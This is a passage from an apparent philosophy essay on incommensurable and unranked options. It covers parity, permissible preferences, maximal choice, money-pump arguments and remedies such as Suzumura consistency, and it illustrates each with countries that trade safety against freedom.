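Joseph Raz accepted the small-improvement argument. He called two options *incommensurable* if neither is better and one of them could be improved without becoming better than the other. He used "incomparable" to mean the same thing.

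Raz thought some options are incommensurable because refusing to compare them is part of what they are. Part of being someone's husband or wife, for example, is refusing to put a price on your time together. This can't explain why safety and freedom would be incommensurable, because governments trade one for the other whenever they change police powers, and nobody thinks they have misunderstood what safety is. If the two countries are incommensurable, it is because both goods matter and nothing about human beings determines how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

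Chang also accepts the argument, but thinks that the options may still be comparable. According to Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008), she holds that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems to be the better artist, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal, but we can compare them.

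Chang argues for this with a chain of small changes. A country with warrants that scored 6 for safety and only 3 for freedom would be behind the country with the powerful police on both, so the two would be comparable. If its freedom score then rose by a tenth of a point at a time, it would reach 7 after forty steps, and the country would match the original one with warrants. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, the original two countries are comparable too.

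Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but a single grain isn't a heap. In the same way, forty steps that each seem to preserve comparability may take us from a clear case of comparability to a clear case of incomparability.

With a fixed range of rates, the police country is better at every rate until the other country's freedom reaches 6, and just above 6 the two are unranked. Chang allows for sharp breaks like this when people compare things by a strict rule, and limits her principle to cases where they balance considerations informally. But vagueness is most likely in those cases, so Elson's objection is hard to avoid. The chain doesn't show whether the countries are on a par or incomparable.

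### More than one permissible preference

Rabinowicz explains all these relations by asking which preferences are rationally permissible for someone familiar with both options:

- One world is better than another if we are required to prefer it.
- Two worlds are equally good if we are required to be indifferent between them.
- They are on a par if we may prefer either one.
- They are incomparable if we may neither prefer one nor be indifferent.

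On this account, if Ann's and Ben's preferences are both permissible, their countries are on a par. Sen's Ashraf, who couldn't rank the ruin of Nineveh against a thousand murders, may face incomparability, but only if it would be a mistake for anybody to have a preference. The four possible attitudes are preferring the first option, preferring the second, being indifferent and having no attitude. At least one must be permissible, so Rabinowicz counts fifteen relations in all, one for each combination of permissible attitudes.

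Rabinowicz considers whole rankings, not just how strongly we may favour each option separately. The philosopher Joshua Gert had proposed giving each option a range of permissible strengths of preference, and calling one option better than another when its lowest strength is above the other's highest. Rabinowicz shows that this can't handle small improvements to both options. Suppose that neither of our two countries is better than the other, and that slightly improving either one wouldn't make it better than the other. Each improved country is better than its own original, so its lowest strength is above its original's highest. One of the originals must have a highest strength at least as great as the other's. The improved version of that country then has a lowest strength above the highest of both originals, so Gert's rule makes it better than the other country, which contradicts our assumption.

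Permissible rankings avoid this problem because they can all place each improved country above its original version and still differ from one another on police and warrants. They serve the same purpose as admissible rankings.

On this account, Ann and Ben need not be mistaken in their preferences, even if there is one ranking with a gap in it. Ann is mistaken if she believes the police country is *better*, but she can prefer it without believing that.

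Rabinowicz's theory doesn't settle which preferences are permissible, so it leaves open which exchange rates shared needs rule out. He also admits a weakness. Most people think transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", but in his theory it depends on whether permissible preferences must be transitive, which is less certain.

His account is compatible with vagueness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how a single model can include both. Such a model seems to fit shared needs best. It is hard to believe that a rate of 1.99 is permissible and 2.01 isn't, so the edges of the range are probably vague. But the case of Ann and Ben can fall well inside the range, and there the difficulty doesn't seem to come from vagueness in the word "better".

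### Choosing without a best option

Sen argues that a government can choose rationally even when it can't rank every pair of options. He distinguishes two meanings of "the best choice". An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal when some pairs are unranked.

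For example, suppose a parliament can choose the country with the powerful police, the country with warrants, or a third country that has warrants but makes everybody carry an identity card. The third scores 6 for safety and 6.9 for freedom. None of the three is optimal, because the police country is unranked against each of the others. But the identity-card country isn't maximal either, because the country with warrants alone is better. The parliament therefore has a good reason to reject identity cards, and may choose either of the other two countries.

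Sen says Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks, "died for the cause of 'optimal choice'". Eating from either haystack was plainly better than starving, so the ass had an excellent reason to choose one of them, even though it had no reason to choose the left one over the right.

The same advice applies whether or not the gap is permanent. Sen calls a ranking *tentatively* incomplete if more information or thought might complete it, and *assertively* incomplete if our reasoning has gone as far as it can. A minister who has to decide tonight can't wait for next year's crime figures, so she should choose an option that, given what she knows now, isn't worse than any other. Sen accepts that she can't choose among the maximal options by reasoning alone, and doesn't think this is regrettable.

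### Money pumps

Maximal choices can go wrong when people make several of them in a row. Suppose the country has warrants, and its parliament gives the police greater powers instead. Some years later, parliament brings back warrants, which it can only do by also introducing identity cards. Neither change was for the worse, because greater police powers are unranked against both warrants alone and warrants with identity cards. Yet the country has ended up with warrants and identity cards, which is worse than the warrants alone that it could have kept.

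Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because in the usual version someone loses money at each turn. The losses can be large. If every change of system lowers the country's freedom by a tenth of a point, then twenty changes to powerful police and twenty back to warrants lower it from 7 to 3, even though the parliament never moved to a country that was worse than the one it had.

Broome discusses a version of this based on a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe passage on Monday and accepts a more dangerous one on Tuesday. Neither choice looks wrong on its own, but he should not have taken the dangerous passage when he could have had the safe one.

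Broome thinks vagueness best explains what went wrong. In our example, bringing in the powerful police made things worse at any rate below 1.5, and going back to warrants with identity cards made things worse at any rate above 1.45. Every rate is below 1.5 or above 1.45, so the parliament definitely made a mistake, though there may be no fact about which change was the mistake.

Rabinowicz can say something similar, because no permissible ranking favours both changes. Broome objects that the student may have changed his preference overnight, and that it is hard to show that this change was impermissible. But Broome's own explanation gives little more guidance on the second day. Broome denies that the first choice obliges the student to stay in France, since the student may have come to regret it. So even if vagueness explains why the two choices were wrong together, it doesn't show that he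 should refuse the second boat.

### Whether the pump shows that rankings must be complete

Some philosophers conclude that an incomplete ranking is irrational. The two-step pump is a weak argument for this, because no one has to go through with it. A parliament that sees the second change coming can keep its warrants, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, thinks rationality requires it to. Moving to the powerful police can't lead to anything better than warrants and might lead to something worse.

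He then designs a longer pump that turns this caution against the person who has it. Suppose the country has warrants, and its parliament will get up to four offers, in this order:

1. warrants with identity cards (6 for safety and 6.9 for freedom)
2. warrants with identity cards and a curfew (6 and 6.8)
3. powerful police (8 and 4)
4. powerful police with identity cards (8 and 3.9)

If it accepts an offer, there are no more. If it refuses all four, it keeps warrants without identity cards.

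Gustafsson reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where the parliament might accept police with identity cards, since that isn't worse than warrants. A cautious parliament that reaches the third offer would accept it and get police without identity cards, because refusing could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything better. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between the curfew and the powerful police. These are unranked, so it might accept the curfew. Refusing the first offer could then lead to the curfew, which is worse than identity cards alone, and couldn't lead to anything better. So the cautious parliament accepts the first offer, and ends up with identity cards that it could have avoided by refusing everything.

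Gustafsson can't accept the obvious reply, that it should refuse every offer, because he assumes that only the options still ahead matter at each point. On that assumption, an earlier plan to keep refusing doesn't bind it when the fourth offer comes. *Money pumps* of this kind are therefore only as convincing as their assumptions. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum essay for people who work on AI safety, stresses that money pumps aren't mathematical proofs and argues that a crucial assumption in the money pump for completeness is likely to be false.

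Even if the money-pump argument succeeded, it wouldn't help the argument from shared needs. Ann always uses a rate of 2 and Ben always uses a rate of 1, so nobody can pump either of them. Any other fixed rate would protect them equally well. At most, the money-pump argument could show that each person or parliament ought to settle on some rate, but people with the same needs could still settle on different ones.

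### Two ways to stop the pump

People with incomplete rankings can protect themselves by remembering what they have turned down. When two options are unranked, they could refuse to choose one that is worse than something they gave up earlier. Under this rule, a parliament that has given up warrants cannot go back to warrants with identity cards. It can also refuse all four of Gustafsson's offers.

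Gustafsson objects that this commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Once the parliament has brought in the powerful police, warrants without identity cards are no longer available, and it shouldn't matter that they once were. Suppose two countries have powerful police and can change to warrants with identity cards, but only one of them used to have warrants. The rule forbids the change in that country and allows it in the other, though their futures would be exactly alike.

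That is a real drawback, but it seems bearable for one person, because the rule only limits their choice among options that reason doesn't rank and never requires them to accept a worse one. It is harder to accept for a country, where the people who have to live with the police may not be the ones who voted for them.

The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a consistency test that is weaker than transitivity and doesn't require completeness. A ranking is *Suzumura consistent* if, whenever we line up worlds so that each is at least as good as the next, the last is never better than the first. Every transitive ranking passes, even if it leaves some pairs of worlds unranked, and Suzumura proved that a ranking has a completion if and only if it passes. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, singles out this idea as one of Suzumura's important contributions.

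Suzumura's condition doesn't stop the pump unless we add a rule for choosing, because an unranked world isn't at least as good as the one people already have. Suppose the rule is that people move only to a world that is at least as good as their current one. The condition then implies that the world they started with can't be better than the one where they finish, however many offers they get.

This is also why we shouldn't treat unranked worlds as ties. If we did, the police country would count as at least as good as the country with warrants, and the country with warrants and identity cards would count as at least as good as the police country. Both changes would then be allowed, which would make the pump possible again.

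The rule's drawback is that it favours whatever people already have. A country with powerful police and a country that requires warrants would each keep its system, even if it got that system by accident. The rule also gives no guidance to a newly independent state that has neither.

### What a fair procedure adds

When reasons don't settle a choice, people could decide by another consideration, such as cost, but this can cause a new problem. Suppose warrants with identity cards are the cheapest system, powerful police cost more, and warrants without identity cards cost the most. A parliament with all three options first rejects warrants with identity cards, because warrants without them are better, and then picks the police, because they are the cheaper of the two remaining options. But if warrants without cards weren't available, it would choose warrants with cards over the police. So removing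 an option it wasn't going to choose would change its choice. Andersson and Herlitz describe the same problem with three fruits, and add that if people compare the options two at a time, their choices go in a circle.

A vote or a lottery over all the maximal options at once avoids this. It also gives people a reason to accept the result that they wouldn't have if a minister had picked her favourite. Ann can't complain that the country ignored her ranking if it counted equally with Ben's. If everyone agrees in advance that the decision will stand for ten years, the country also has some protection against the pump. Its citizens then have a better reason to respect the earlier choice than the fact that someone made it.

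Unranked options also raise the question of who should decide. Andersson and Herlitz mention two medical treatments, one that would give a patient a longer life and another that would give a healthier one. If neither is better for the patient's health, a doctor who wants to promote health can let the patient choose without compromising that aim. They suggest that societies may have a similar right to settle some questions for themselves, such as whether to permit a minaret in a neighbourhood where many refugees have suffered violence in the name of Islam.

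A vote may also be *evidence* of which option is better, depending on what unranked cases are. If there is a correct rate that nobody knows, and voters are more likely to be right about it than wrong, a large majority for the police country is a reason to think it is better. But it is hard to see why voters would be good at detecting a rate that can't be worked out from facts about human needs. If "better" is vague, or if either preference is permissible, there is no correct rate for them to detect. That is why Gert could recommend voting among acceptable options without thinking the winner was the best of them.

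Voting can still affect how good the outcome is, because a world includes how people reached their decisions. Once citizens have voted for the powerful police, a government that imposed warrants anyway would override them, which could make its choice worse. If they had voted for warrants, choosing the powerful police could have been worse for the same reason.
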